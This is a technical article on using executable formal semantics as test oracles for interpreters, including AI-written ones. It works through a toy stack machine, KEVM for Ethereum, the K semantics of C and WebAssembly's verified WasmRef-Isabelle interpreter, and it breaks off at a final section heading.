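# Executable formal semantics as test oracles for AI-written interpreters

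## What is an executable formal semantics, and how can it check another interpreter?

An executable formal semantics is a runnable mathematical definition of a programming language. It specifies what every program in the language does, and running it on a program produces that program's result. It can therefore serve as a test oracle, a means of deciding whether a test's output is correct. To check another interpreter, an engineer runs it and the definition on the same programs and looks for results that differ.

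The other implementation here is an interpreter, a program that takes another program as input and runs it. Python's usual implementation is one, and web browsers contain others for the code that pages send them. Language models write interpreters too, and whoever receives one has to find out whether it is correct. Reading the code is slow, and a human reader can easily miss the same unusual cases that the code fails to handle. Comparing the interpreter with an executable semantics tests its behaviour alone. This is still uncommon for AI-written interpreters. For most of the documented ones, developers relied on a fixed test suite or an existing implementation of the language. Both differ from an executable semantics as oracles, and a very small language is enough to show how.

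### A stack machine in five rules

A toy machine with three instructions can serve as an example. It works on a stack, a pile of numbers that a program can read or change only at the top. `const n` puts the number n on top. `add` takes off the top two numbers and puts back their sum, and `div` takes off the top two and puts back the lower one divided by the upper one. The machine copies the arithmetic of WebAssembly, a low-level code format for web browsers and other environments. W3C's *Introduction* (2026) to version 3.0 of the WebAssembly standard explains that WebAssembly is a stack machine too. All numbers are 32-bit signed integers, so they run from −2³¹ (−2,147,483,648) to 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647). This range has one more negative number than positive numbers, which causes a problem later.

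In the rules below, the part before the bar is the stack, with its top on the right, and the part after the bar is the rest of the program.

```
(const)   ⟨ s | const n, p ⟩    →  ⟨ s, n | p ⟩
(add)     ⟨ s, a, b | add, p ⟩  →  ⟨ s, wrap(a + b) | p ⟩
(div)     ⟨ s, a, b | div, p ⟩  →  ⟨ s, trunc(a / b) | p ⟩   if b ≠ 0 and not (a = −2³¹ and b = −1)
(div-0)   ⟨ s, a, b | div, p ⟩  →  trap                      if b = 0
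(div-ov)  ⟨ s, a, b | div, p ⟩  →  trap                      if a = −2³¹ and b = −1
```

Here `wrap` adds or subtracts 2³² to bring an out-of-range sum back into range, and `trunc` drops the fraction, so −7 divided by 2 gives −3, not −4. A trap is a run-time error defined by the language. It stops the run at once and passes the error to the surrounding system. The last rule is needed because −2³¹ divided by −1 is 2³¹, one more than the largest available number. The W3C specification leaves signed division without a result in only two cases, division by zero and this overflow. Under the rules in WebAssembly's *Instructions* chapter, a binary operation with no result traps, so the real language covers both cases with a single rule.

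A program finishes when nothing remains after the bar, and its result is the number on top of the stack. One short program, call it program A, runs like this:

```
  ⟨  | const −7, const 2, div, const 20, add ⟩
→ ⟨ −7 | const 2, div, const 20, add ⟩
→ ⟨ −7, 2 | div, const 20, add ⟩
→ ⟨ −3 | const 20, add ⟩
→ ⟨ −3, 20 | add ⟩
→ ⟨ 17 |  ⟩
```

In small-step rules like these, each arrow is one step of computation, and a run is a chain of arrows. The style dates from Plotkin's 1981 *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*.

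Big-step rules skip the chain and relate a program directly to its outcome. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) traces them to Kahn in 1987; lecture slides from the University of Cambridge credit Milner as well. For the toy machine, write (s, p) ⇓ s′ when running the whole of p from stack s ends with stack s′. Each instruction then needs its own entry, much as before, and one further rule glues programs together:

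```
(seq)   if (s, p) ⇓ s′ and (s′, q) ⇓ s″, then (s, p q) ⇓ s″
```

Under a companion rule, if p traps, the whole program traps. The semantics now describes Program A by the single fact that it starts from the empty stack and ends with 17. The intermediate stacks appear only in the justification of that fact.

Big-step rules are often shorter, but they lose a distinction. Some programs run for ever, and others reach a state in which no rule applies, such as ⟨ 5 | add ⟩, where `add` wants two numbers and finds one. In a plain big-step semantics both simply have no outcome. As the textbook chapter Software Foundations' *Small-step Operational Semantics* explains, a language designer wants to permit the first and rule out the second, and small-step rules can tell them apart. (WebAssembly rules out the second by type-checking every program before it runs.)

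### Why rules do not run by themselves

The five small-step rules above can be turned into a program in a few minutes, because at most one of them fits any given state and it is easy to tell which. The choice depends on the next instruction and, for `div`, also on the top two numbers on the stack. Not every set of rules is this easy to run. A set of rules defines a relation, or collection of before-and-after pairs, and a relation need not come with a method for finding the "after". For example, the (seq) rule doesn't specify where to split a program. Program A has five instructions, so it can be split into two non-empty parts in four different places. Every split leads to 17, but a machine running the rule has to choose one.

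Real semantics have worse forms of this problem. In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, Watt (2018) presents a mechanized semantics of WebAssembly, meaning one written in a proof assistant (a program that checks proofs), in this case Isabelle. He describes its rules as "not directly executable". Some of them split the program into an active part and its surroundings, but the program text gives no direct way to find the split. The rules for passing a trap outwards allow steps in several orders, and a direct execution would have to track all of them, even though they lead to the same final result. The rules also rearrange lists in ways too slow for any sensible implementation.

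One remedy is a tool that executes the rules as written. Isabelle can do this for suitable definitions, a process called animation, and the K framework generates interpreters for whole languages from their rules. The user then has to trust the tool and write rules in a form it can execute.

Watt chose the other remedy and wrote a separate verified interpreter, an ordinary function with a machine-checked proof that it is sound, meaning that the rules allow any result it returns. The function takes one step at a time until it reaches a result or an error. Isabelle accepts only functions that provably stop, and WebAssembly programs may loop forever, so Watt gave the interpreter a supply of "fuel" that shrinks with each step. A state in which no rule applies becomes an explicit error. Keeping the interpreter separate lets people compare the rules line by line with the official standard, while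 the interpreter can be faster. This approach requires a proof, and soundness alone does not guarantee that the interpreter returns an answer for every program.

### The oracle problem

A computer can generate millions of test programs, but it is much harder to know what each one should do. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and they trace the term to William Howden in 1978. They observe that most testers in industry have no formal specification and end up checking results by hand.

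Differential testing avoids part of this problem by running two or more implementations on the same inputs and looking for different results. The classic account, *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), describes testing C compilers at the computer company Digital with randomly generated programs. When neither compiler is the reference, a difference shows only that at least one of them is probably wrong, and someone still has to work out which. If an executable semantics replaces one of the compilers, that question mostly goes away, because the tester can use the semantics to check whether the other implementation's answer is one the language allows.

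Suppose, then, that a language model receives a prose description of the toy machine and returns this interpreter in the programming language Go:

```go
func run(program []Instr) (int32, error) {
    var stack []int32
    pop := func() int32 {
        v := stack[len(stack)-1]
        stack = stack[:len(stack)-1]
        return v
    }
    for _, in := range program {
        switch in.Op {
        case Const:
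            stack = append(stack, in.Value)
        case Add:
            b, a := pop(), pop()
            stack = append(stack, a+b)
        case Div:
            b, a := pop(), pop()
            if b == 0 {
                return 0, errors.New("trap: divide by zero")
            }
            stack = append(stack, a/b)
        }
    }
    return pop(), nil
}
```

It looks fine. It takes the operands in the right order, it checks for zero, and Go's addition and division on 32-bit integers wrap and truncate as the rules require. On program A it returns 17, in agreement with the semantics. Program B is `const −2147483647, const −1, add, const −1, div`:

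| Instruction | Stack under the rules | Stack in the Go interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| `const −2147483647` | −2147483647 | −2147483647 |
| `const −1` | −2147483647, −1 | −2147483647, −1 |
| `add` | −2147483648 | −2147483648 |
| `const −1` | −2147483648, −1 | −2147483648, −1 |
| `div` | trap | −2147483648 |

The code has no check for the second trap, so Go's own operator handles the division. A developer who signed as Richard ran into this mismatch while building a WebAssembly backend for the Go compiler. According to the specifications he quoted, dividing the most negative integer by −1 returns the same integer in Go but has an undefined result in WebAssembly.

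The wrapped answer is a plausible error because it would be correct for a simulator of RISC-V, an open processor design. Under RISC-V's *divw* (2024) instruction, the most negative number divided by −1 is the most negative number, and division by zero yields −1 without an error. On processors of the i386 family, according to GNU documentation, the same division raises a signal that by default kills the program. The correct behavior for the toy machine therefore depends on its language, and determining it requires a definition of that language, not just arithmetic.

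### What a divergence proves, and what agreement does not

Program B is a divergence, a program on which the interpreter and the oracle give results that differ in a way the language does not allow. If the oracle is right, this one program disproves the claim under test, that the interpreter is correct on all programs.

Agreement, however, doesn't show that the interpreter is correct. It agrees with the semantics on Program A and would agree on a great many other programs. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of operands for `div`, and exactly one of them shows the error. Testing a billion random pairs a second would take about 585 years on average to find it. A generator that more often picks boundary values, such as 0, 1, −1 and the two ends of the range, would find it almost immediately, but only because someone already suspected that errors are more common at those values.

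Fixing the divergence doesn't show that the interpreter is correct, either. Suppose the model changes the interpreter to trap whenever the divisor is −1. The interpreter now agrees with the semantics on programs A and B, but it is arguably worse than before, because dividing 6 by −1 traps instead of giving −6. "Testing is always incomplete", as McKeeman put it, since an interpreter can pass any finite set of programs and still be wrong on the next one.

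Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. They call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, and sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct. A divergence from the oracle shows that an interpreter is wrong only if the oracle is complete. Some languages permit several answers to one program. Under the W3C's WebAssembly standard, for example, certain floating-point operations may return any of several bit patterns for "not a number", and an oracle that accepts only one of them will reject correct interpreters. The C standard places no requirement at all on some programs, so two compilers may differ on them while both are correct. A pass shows that the interpreter handled a given program correctly only if the oracle is sound. Even an oracle with both properties gives no verdict on programs that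 were not run.

### Test suites and other implementations as oracles

A conformance suite is a fixed set of programs with expected results. Debian's copy of *int_exprs.wast*, a file from WebAssembly's suite, contains functions that divide a number by itself, and assertions that calling them with 0 must trap with the message "integer divide by zero". These assertions are meant to catch a compiler that simplifies x/x to 1. Because the expected results were written in advance, the suite can't check an interpreter's result on any other program. It helps with the Go interpreter above only if one of its writers thought to test the lowest integer with −1. An executable semantics can compute the expected result for a program that a generator has just produced.

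An existing production implementation can do that as well, but it lacks authority. In April 2026, *LLInt/BBQ JIT Discrepancy in WebAssembly div/rem Constant Folding* (parkjuny, 2026) reported that WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, gave two different results for the same pair of numbers. WebKit starts a WebAssembly function in an interpreter and switches to compiled code if the function runs often enough. The remainder of the lowest integer divided by −1 is 0, and the interpreter returned 0. After about 840 calls in the reporter's test, WebKit switched to the compiled version, which threw an overflow error. The compiler had wrongly applied the trap for signed division to remainders and unsigned division, an error that resembles the overzealous repair above. WebKit's developers committed a fix within a week.

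A bug report in the Bytecode Alliance archive for Wasmtime, another WebAssembly engine, describes the opposite mistake. On one processor family, Wasmtime's code generator missed the overflow trap for 8-bit and 16-bit signed division because it tested for overflow at 32 bits. WebAssembly's own number types are 32 or 64 bits wide, so WebAssembly programs don't perform these divisions and would not have exposed the error. Ordinary WebAssembly programs could trigger WebKit's error, however, so anyone using its compiled code as the oracle before the fix could have marked a correct interpreter as wrong. An executable semantics can also contain mistakes of this kind. But where a language community has adopted the semantics as its definition, a production engine that disagrees with it is wrong by definition, whereas a disagreement between two engines doesn't establish which one is wrong.

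Comparing AI-written programs only with one another is the weakest arrangement in this respect. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample many candidate programs from one model, run them on automatically generated inputs, group them by behaviour and keep the most central member of the largest group. They report consistent improvements with four language models, and this is probably a sensible way to choose when a task has no tests. They call the result a pseudo-oracle, which is a fair name because the majority can be wrong. If nine out of ten interpreters written in Go pass the lowest integer and −1 to Go's division operator, the nine agree, and the comparison counts against the one that correctly traps.

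## How do K definitions of the Ethereum machine and of C run as interpreters?

The K framework executes a language's rules as written, so nobody has to write a separate interpreter the way Watt did for WebAssembly. Researchers have used K to define C, Java, JavaScript and the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain. The EVM and C make very different oracles because the EVM allows exactly one result for a given program and starting state, while C often allows several and, for some programs, any result.

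### Syntax, cells and rules

A K definition starts with a grammar, which K uses to parse programs. It then declares a configuration, the complete state of a running program, divided into named cells. In KEVM, the K definition of the EVM, separate cells hold the stack, the position of the next instruction, and the gas, a budget that every instruction reduces. The rest of the definition consists of rewrite rules. Each has a pattern on the left of an arrow and a replacement on the right, and K may apply the rule whenever the current state matches the pattern.

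Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues (2017), in *KEVM*, give this rule for fetching the operands of any instruction that takes two:

```
rule <op> #exec [ BOP:BinStackOp => BOP W0 W1 ] ... </op>
     <wordStack> W0 : W1 : WS => WS </wordStack>
```

The `op` cell contains the work still to do, and `wordStack` contains the stack, with its top on the left. `BOP` stands for the instruction, `W0` and `W1` for the top two numbers, and `WS` for everything below them. If the stack has at least two numbers, K removes the top two and places them beside the instruction, changing both cells in a single step. The three dots are part of K's notation and match whatever else the cell contains.

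A second rule handles addition by replacing `ADD W0 W1` with `W0 +Word W1 ~> #push`. The operator `+Word` adds and wraps at 2²⁵⁶, since EVM numbers are 256 bits wide. The symbol `~>` means "followed by", and `#push` puts the sum on the stack.

Cells that a rule doesn't mention stay as they are. This matters in practice because the full configuration has more than 70 cells, according to a later paper by Hildenbrandt, Saxena and colleagues (2018), also titled *KEVM*. The configuration holds the balance, code and stored data of every account as well as the running program. The next step happens at the front of the `op` cell, so there is no ambiguity about how to divide the program, which was the difficulty with the (seq) rule for the toy machine.

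K generates a parser and an interpreter from the grammar, configuration and rules. The interpreter looks for a rule that matches the state, applies it, and repeats until no rule matches. K also generates a prover, which applies the same rules to states that contain unknowns instead of particular numbers. The *KEVM* documentation from Runtime Verification, the company that maintains the Ethereum definition, describes one K backend for ordinary runs, built on the LLVM compiler toolkit, and another for symbolic runs, written in Haskell.

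The 2017 report illustrates what the prover adds with a short EVM loop that sums the numbers from 1 to N. A test can check that the loop returns 55 when N is 10. Hildenbrandt and colleagues proved that for every N from 0 to 2¹²⁸ − 1, the loop leaves N(N + 1)/2 on the stack and uses exactly 52N + 27 units of gas, provided it starts with enough gas and stack space. The proof failed whenever they left out one of these conditions. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Verification Tool for Ethereum VM Bytecode*, later tuned the prover for real contracts. Since the interpreter and the prover share their rules, every test the interpreter passes is also some evidence that the rules used in the proofs are correct.

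### Two instructions and their gas

The sender of an Ethereum transaction sets a gas limit and pays for the gas used. The limit stops programs from running forever, because a program that runs out of gas fails. The network then undoes the transaction's changes, but the sender still pays for the gas used.

Suppose the program `PUSH(1, 5) ; ADD` starts with 7 on the stack and 10 units of gas left. The first instruction pushes the one-byte number 5.

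| Point in the run | Position | Stack (top first) | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| After `PUSH(1, 5)` | 2 | 5, 7 | 7 |
| After `ADD` | 3 | 12 | 4 |

The position advances by two after the push because the number 5 takes up its own byte in the program. Each instruction here uses three units of gas. A debugger session in the 2017 report shows a push reducing the gas from 99,997 to 99,994, and *A Semantic Framework for the Security Analysis* gives the same constant amount for `ADD`.

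K takes many small steps between one row of the table and the next. An internal command, `#next`, looks up the instruction at the current position and queues the work for it. KEVM saves the state, then checks that the instruction exists, that the stack has enough items and will not overflow, and that any jump has a valid target. It then charges the gas, carries out the instruction and moves the position forward. In the debugger session, one push took 17 rewriting steps.

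The same program fails if it starts with 5 units of gas. The push leaves 2 units, `ADD` costs 3, and KEVM raises an exception that discards the queued work and restores the saved state. An interpreter that returned 12 here would be wrong even though its arithmetic is right. An interpreter that charged 2 units for `ADD` would produce the correct stack in the first run but leave a different amount of gas than KEVM. A tester who compares only returned values would miss this second error in any run with enough gas to finish.

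The EVM also differs from WebAssembly and the toy machine in ways that could easily mislead a human or AI programmer. `DIV` divides the top number on the stack by the one below it, the opposite order from the other two machines. Division by zero returns 0 instead of trapping.

Ethereum's developers have changed the gas charges for operations several times, and every client must still be able to replay old transactions with the old charges. KEVM therefore takes the list of charges, called a fee schedule, as a parameter. For instance, each byte of an exponent adds 10 units of gas under KEVM's default schedule and 50 under a later one named EIP158. The expected result of a test can change with the schedule, so a tester has to give KEVM and the generated interpreter the same one.

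### What KEVM's test results show

Different teams write Ethereum clients in different programming languages, but all the clients must get exactly the same results from the same transactions. Disagreements have split the network by accident. The Ethereum Foundation publishes a conformance suite to catch disagreements early.

In 2017 the VMTests part of this suite contained 40,683 tests. Hildenbrandt and colleagues report that KEVM passed all the well-formed ones. They found one malformed test, which the suite's maintainers confirmed. An earlier executable semantics, written in the specification language Lem, could not run the whole suite because it modelled calls between contracts only loosely.

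KEVM passed all 40,683 tests, but the expected results came from cpp-ethereum, a client written in C++. Passing therefore shows only that KEVM agreed with one existing implementation on the instructions that the suite tested. To find untested instructions, the researchers marked every KEVM rule that fired during the tests and looked at the rules that never fired. The suite had no tests of invalid instructions or of `DELEGATECALL`, which runs another contract's code on the caller's own data.

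`DELEGATECALL` was also one of the places where the Yellow Paper, the EVM's written specification in English and mathematical notation, was wrong. According to Hildenbrandt and colleagues in the 2018 paper, the Yellow Paper set the gas available to the called code to a number that the program itself supplies. A program could have asked for 2²⁵⁶ − 1 units and run almost without limit. An AI model that implemented this passage faithfully would have written a serious bug, and the VMTests of 2017 would not have caught it.

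The same paper lists milder faults in the Yellow Paper, which described all exceptions as detectable before an instruction runs, although no client seemed to work that way. The KEVM team followed that description in their first version and had to redesign it. The Yellow Paper also left unclear what should happen when an instruction asks for the code of an account that doesn't exist. The team found these problems because they could run their definition against the tests, which can't be done with the Yellow Paper.

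The 2018 paper compares running times with only one client, again cpp-ethereum. It adds a second group of tests, which run whole transactions.

| Tests | KEVM | cpp-ethereum | KEVM's time as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,665 ordinary VMTests | 27 min 10 s | 2 min 17 s | 12 |
| 18 VMTests stress tests | 72 min 31 s | 2 min 25 s | 30 |
| 22,705 ordinary transaction tests | 35 min | 1 min 30 s | 23 |
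| 250 "quadratic" stress tests | 855 min 24 s | 21 s | 2,444 |

At the first row's speed of about 40 milliseconds a test, KEVM could supply expected results for a million small programs in roughly 11 hours on one processor core, which is encouraging for an oracle. But the last row shows that 250 programs took far longer than all the others together, so a tester would need a time limit and would have to treat a timeout as no verdict. The versions of K listed in the 2017 report do not include the LLVM backend, so current speeds are probably different.

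KEVM has been updated as Ethereum has changed. Runtime Verification's *K Semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, a code repository opened in 2016, includes a sample test run under the rules of the Cancun upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation dates Cancun's start on the main network to 13 March 2024 and that of the next upgrade, Prague, to 7 May 2025. Its *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) scheduled the following upgrade, Osaka, for 3 December 2025. Cancun is therefore a documented target for KEVM, but a tester whose interpreter targets Prague or Osaka should first check that the installed release defines that schedule and passes the matching official tests. Newer semantics in proof assistants must also be updated as Ethereum changes, and the Lean definition in Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) also covers Cancun.

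### C programs with several correct results

C leaves more open. The standard doesn't say which side of a `+` a program evaluates first, so this program has two correct results:

```c
int d = 5;

int set(int x) {
    d = x;
    return x;
}

int main(void) {
    return set(2) + 10 / d;
}
```

If the left side goes first, `set(2)` changes `d` to 2, the division gives 5, and the program returns 7. If the right side goes first, the division uses the old value of `d` and gives 2, and the program returns 4. A C interpreter may return either number.

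Chucky Ellison and Grigore Roșu published a K definition of C in *An Executable Formal Semantics of C with Applications* (2012). K can express the free choice of operand order with two rules that match the same state, one moving the left operand to the front of the work queue and the other moving the right. In an ordinary run the interpreter applies one of these rules and produces one result. An oracle for this program therefore needs search mode, which follows every matching rule and collects all the final states, giving 4 and 7.

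With `set(0)` in place of `set(2)`, the program returns 2 when evaluated from the right but divides 10 by 0 when evaluated from the left. Division by zero is undefined behaviour in C, meaning that the standard places no requirement on what happens. K's rule for division applies only if the divisor is not zero, and no other rule covers division by zero, so the run gets stuck with `10 / 0` at the front of the queue and the tool reports an error. The toy machine had an explicit rule that turned division by zero into a trap, whereas the C definition treats it as undefined by having no rule for it.

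Some undefined programs don't get stuck under ordinary rules, though. For example, `(d = 1) + (d = 2)` is undefined because C forbids two assignments to the same variable with no fixed order between them, even though either order looks harmless. (The calls to `set` are different, because C doesn't let the body of one called function interleave with other parts of the expression.) An ordinary assignment rule would store one number and then the other. To catch the error, the definition needs an extra cell that records which memory locations the program has written since the last point at which C requires all earlier effects to be complete. The assignment rule can then block a second write to a recorded location.

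Chris Hathhorn, Ellison and Roșu added many such checks in *Defining the Undefinedness of C* (2015). The work was greater than they had expected and nearly doubled the size of the definition. A plain semantics only needs to give correct programs the right meaning, but one used to filter test programs must also account for what its rules do to incorrect ones.

Ellison and Roșu tested their C definition on 776 programs from the "torture tests" of GCC, a widely used C compiler. It passed 99.2% of them, so it rarely mishandles valid code. Hathhorn and colleagues tested whether the definition rejects invalid code. It detected examples from all 77 categories of undefined behaviour that they counted in the core language of the C11 standard, more than any other tool they tried. This is strong evidence of breadth, but a category can contain many cases, and the result doesn't show that the definition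 catches all of them.

### Filtering tests for a generated C interpreter

A C program with undefined behaviour is useless for testing an interpreter written by a language model, because no result can count against the interpreter. If an engineer doesn't notice the undefined behaviour, the program can also make the interpreter's grade wrong. With `set(0)`, a single run of the semantics that evaluates from right to left would record 2 as the expected result, and an interpreter that evaluates from left to right and stops with an error would fail unfairly.

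The engineer can use the semantics to remove such programs before grading starts, by running each candidate in search mode and discarding it if any evaluation order gets stuck. For the remaining programs, the search also produces every allowed result, and an interpreter passes if its answer is one of them. Sometimes a run gets stuck only because the definition lacks a rule for a legitimate feature of C. The engineer then loses a valid test, which is much better than keeping an invalid one.

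In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (2012), John Regehr and colleagues used a tool based on the K definition of C as one of their checkers for rejecting programs with undefined behaviour. A reducer takes a long program that exposes a compiler bug and repeatedly deletes parts of it to find a short one that still exposes the bug. Deletion easily creates undefined behaviour, for example by removing the line that gives a variable its first value.

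The main obstacle is how much computation the search takes. A sum of ten function calls has 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. Many may lead to the same state, but the search still has to establish that. An engineer who can't run a full search could check a sample of orders and accept that some undefined programs will get through. The filter also checks a program only on the input it received. The same code may divide by zero on another input, so each input needs its own check.

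C leaves some further choices to each implementation, such as the width of an `int`. The engineer has to set these to the same values in the semantics and the interpreter, as with the EVM's fee schedules.

### What K's users have to trust

K can produce a wrong expected result from correct language rules if it misreads the definition or mistranslates it into its internal form, if the backend matches patterns or applies rules incorrectly, or if the built-in integers and maps don't behave as the rules assume. KEVM also relies on external libraries for cryptographic operations, and an error there could have the same effect. K's interpreters run on heavily used software, but they have no machine-checked proof like the one Watt gave for his WebAssembly interpreter.

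Proving all of K correct would be a huge task, and K's developers keep changing the code. In *Towards a Trustworthy Semantics-Based Language Framework via Proof Generation* (2021), Xiaohong Chen, Zhengyao Lin and colleagues proposed the smaller task of checking each run. K produces a mathematical proof that the run's final state follows from its starting state by the rules of the definition, and a small, separate program checks that proof. If the backend applies a rule wrongly, the proof fails the check, so the user no longer has to trust the backend for that run.

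The user still has to trust the language rules, K's translation of them, and the proof checker. These are part of the trusted base, which must be right for the verdict to hold. The 2021 version also assumed that the built-in arithmetic was correct, and it was tested on small benchmark programs, not on a definition as large as the one for C. Generating and checking a proof takes extra time, so for an engineer with a million test programs it would probably make sense to request proofs only where the generated interpreter and K disagree.

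Even then, a proof of one run establishes only that the rules allow K's result. If the EVM definition is deterministic, no other result can be correct, so the proof is enough to fail an interpreter that disagrees. But a C program can have more than one allowed result, so a proof that the first program above can return 4 is no evidence against an interpreter that returns 7. To fail that interpreter, the engineer would need to know that no allowed order of evaluation produces 7, which depends on the search being complete.

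## How did WebAssembly's formal semantics become a fuzzing oracle?

C is hard to test against an oracle because many C programs have several correct results. WebAssembly's designers deliberately left much less open. In code that makes no calls to its host environment, Watt finds only two sources of non-determinism: the bit patterns of "not a number" values and the instruction that requests more memory, which the standard allows to fail. Nearly every program unaffected by these has a single correct result.

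WebAssembly is a good language for fuzzing, which is testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In 2022 the developers of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly engine, began fuzzing it against an interpreter with a machine-checked proof of correctness. People wrote Wasmtime, but a tester could connect an AI-written WebAssembly interpreter to the same oracle in much the same way.

### A standard in three forms

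The WebAssembly standard defines the language's syntax, type system and execution in self-contained mathematical terms. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) reports that the designers worked on these rules from the start. The standard also explains each rule in English and comes with an official reference interpreter written in OCaml. According to *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec*, the designers have to add each new feature to the formal rules, the prose and the reference interpreter before they can standardize it.

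The rules are few enough for one person to study. Watt's 2018 paper counts 171 individual instructions but only 28 abstract operations, since 32-bit and 64-bit integer addition, for example, are versions of the same operation. The working group's original paper used 46 rules to cover them all. Watt used 65 in Isabelle, partly because he split some arithmetic rules by number type. His rules and definitions took up about 700 lines, and the whole project, including proofs, about 11,000.

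### What the mechanizations found

WebAssembly has two main mechanizations. WasmCert-Isabelle grew out of Watt's 2018 work, and WasmCert-Coq uses a different proof assistant, Rocq (formerly Coq). Rao (2025) explains in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* that WasmCert-Coq took its first definitions from Watt's.

Much of the early work concerned the type system and validation, the type check that every program has to pass before it runs. Validation would reject a program like `const 5, add`, on which the toy machine gets stuck. Two theorems together show that a valid program never does:

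- Preservation: if a valid program takes a step, what remains is still valid and has the same result type.
- Progress: a valid program has either finished, with values or a trap, or can take another step.

Watt could not complete the proofs until the people writing the standard had corrected several faults. Some of these made the type system unsound, so an engine that followed the draft could have accepted a program and still lost the guarantees that validation should give. *Mechanising WebAssembly* reports that the draft's progress property had a trivial counterexample. Watt found another fault when he modelled calls to the host environment, such as the browser running a WebAssembly program. The original paper had not formalized these calls, and the specification's treatment of them broke type soundness.

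Rao also reports finding several errors in the standard and helping to fix them. Maja Trela, then a student at Cambridge, found no issue in the official definition of instantiation, the process that loads a WebAssembly module and prepares its memory and variables. Trela's *Extending a WebAssembly formalisation* (2022) proves in around a thousand lines of Isabelle that instantiation always produces a well-typed state.

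However, that definition can't run as written because it is circular. It computes the initial values of a module's global variables using the loaded module, which already contains those variables. A rule can be circular in this way, but a program needs a value to start from. Earlier work on the verified interpreter had therefore supplied an executable version of instantiation and proved it equivalent to the circular one.

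### Why the reference interpreter was too slow

The obvious oracle for Wasmtime was the official reference interpreter. In a discussion, Fallin and Watt (2022) recommended it to someone who wanted a readable implementation, since its OCaml code essentially mirrors the standard's rules. Mirroring the rules also made the interpreter slow.

The rules represent a function call by wrapping the called function's code in a layer, with the caller's remaining code outside. Blocks and loops add layers of their own. After three nested calls, the program looks roughly like this:

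```
call 1 ( call 2 ( call 3 ( next instruction, … ) … ) … )
```

An interpreter that mirrors the rules has to work inwards from the outermost layer at every step. If a function calls itself 10,000 levels deep and takes one step at each level, the interpreter passes through 1 + 2 + … + 10,000 layers, or about 50 million. Doubling the depth to 20,000 quadruples this to about 200 million, so the running time is quadratic in the depth. Random program generators easily produce deep recursion and long loops, so a fuzzer will sometimes spend most of its time waiting for one program.

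Chris Fallin, a Wasmtime developer, reported that the team had patched one source of quadratic behaviour in its local copy of the reference interpreter but expected to find others. The patch also didn't suit the official version, whose maintainers wanted to keep the code close to the written rules. Fallin suggested limiting the interpreter to very short programs that execute one instruction, or a few in a straight line. This would still have checked complicated arithmetic, but not long runs with many calls.

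In February 2022 Watt, writing as conrad-watt (2022) in *Agenda item 03-17*, offered the Wasmtime project an alternative, a modified copy of the reference interpreter that he maintained. It stored a running program's state more efficiently, which avoided the quadratic behaviour. He had generated its core from his Isabelle mechanization and verified that core against the rules. The Bytecode Alliance archive shows Wasmtime developers reviewing his change to their fuzzer nine days later.

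### Two interpreters and two proofs

The system became known as WasmRef-Isabelle. The difficulty in building it was that a proof is easiest for an interpreter that resembles the rules, while fuzzing needs a fast one. Trela (2024), in *WasmRef-Isabelle*, describes the solution as two interpreters, with one proof connecting the slower interpreter to the rules and another connecting the two interpreters:

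```
WebAssembly rules  ←— proof 1 —  pure interpreter  ←— proof 2 —  monadic interpreter  —→  OCaml program
    (a relation)                   (uses lists)                     (uses arrays)
```

This is a two-step refinement proof. A refinement proof shows that a more abstract definition allows everything a less abstract one can do. The rules at the left end are WasmCert-Isabelle's.

The pure interpreter never changes data in place. To store a number in WebAssembly's memory, it makes a new list that differs from the old one in one position. Such lists are easy to reason about, but reaching the millionth entry takes about a million steps. The pure interpreter is a modified version of the verified interpreter from 2018. Like the proof for that earlier interpreter, the first proof shows that the rules allow the pure interpreter's results.

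The monadic interpreter has nearly the same structure but keeps memories and variables in arrays, where reading or changing any entry takes the same short time. It is named after the monad, a way of chaining operations that have side effects. Isabelle's logic has no side effects, so the interpreter represents each operation as a function that takes the whole contents of the computer's memory and returns a result and the new contents.

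The instruction `local.get k` is a simple example of how the second proof works. It copies local variable number k to the stack. The two versions differ roughly like this:

```
pure:      if k < length of L, push entry k of the list L; otherwise report a crash
monadic:   read entry k of the array A; push it
```

Trela proved a statement about the monadic version in three parts, a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition:

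```
{ A holds the same values as L }
    monadic local.get k
{ the result equals the pure version's result, and A still holds the same values as L }
```

A statement of this form, called a Hoare triple, means that if the precondition holds and the code finishes successfully, the postcondition holds afterwards. The monadic version has no explicit check on k, so it crashes if k is too large. The triple is still true, because it covers only successful runs.

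Arrays raise a problem that lists don't, because two names can refer to the same array. If A and B are both arrays of zeros and the program writes 1 to B, A also changes if it is the same array. An ordinary Hoare triple would have to rule this out for every pair, and 100 arrays have 4,950 pairs. Trela used separation logic, which has a special form of "and" for facts about separate parts of memory. When facts about A and B are joined this way, writing to B leaves every fact about A intact, so nobody has to list the pairs.

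However, functions from the same WebAssembly module share that module's memories and variables, so their descriptions can't cover separate parts of the computer's memory. Trela kept one list of all loaded modules, described each module once in that list, and required each function only to refer to an entry on it.

Isabelle's automatic methods completed the second proof for 24 of WebAssembly's 39 basic instructions once Trela had specified which definitions to expand. The others took more manual work. While proving the interpreter sound, she found and fixed a bug in it. The interpreter had earlier passed the official test suite, so the suite may well have missed this bug. According to her slides, the second proof took a few months as a fourth-year student project, which is very little time for a verified component in industrial use.

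In the last step, called extraction, Isabelle translates the monadic interpreter into OCaml. The logic represents an array write as a function from one memory state to the next, but the extracted program uses an ordinary OCaml assignment to change the array in place. The program therefore gets the speed of arrays without carrying an explicit copy of memory.

Neither proof covers this translation. Trela lists Isabelle's extraction tools, some custom translations and the OCaml compiler among the things a user has to trust. The user also has to trust the parts of the reference interpreter that remain around the verified core, such as the code that reads a WebAssembly file. If that code decoded a constant in a test program incorrectly, the verified core would give the correct result for a different program.

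### How fast the oracle became

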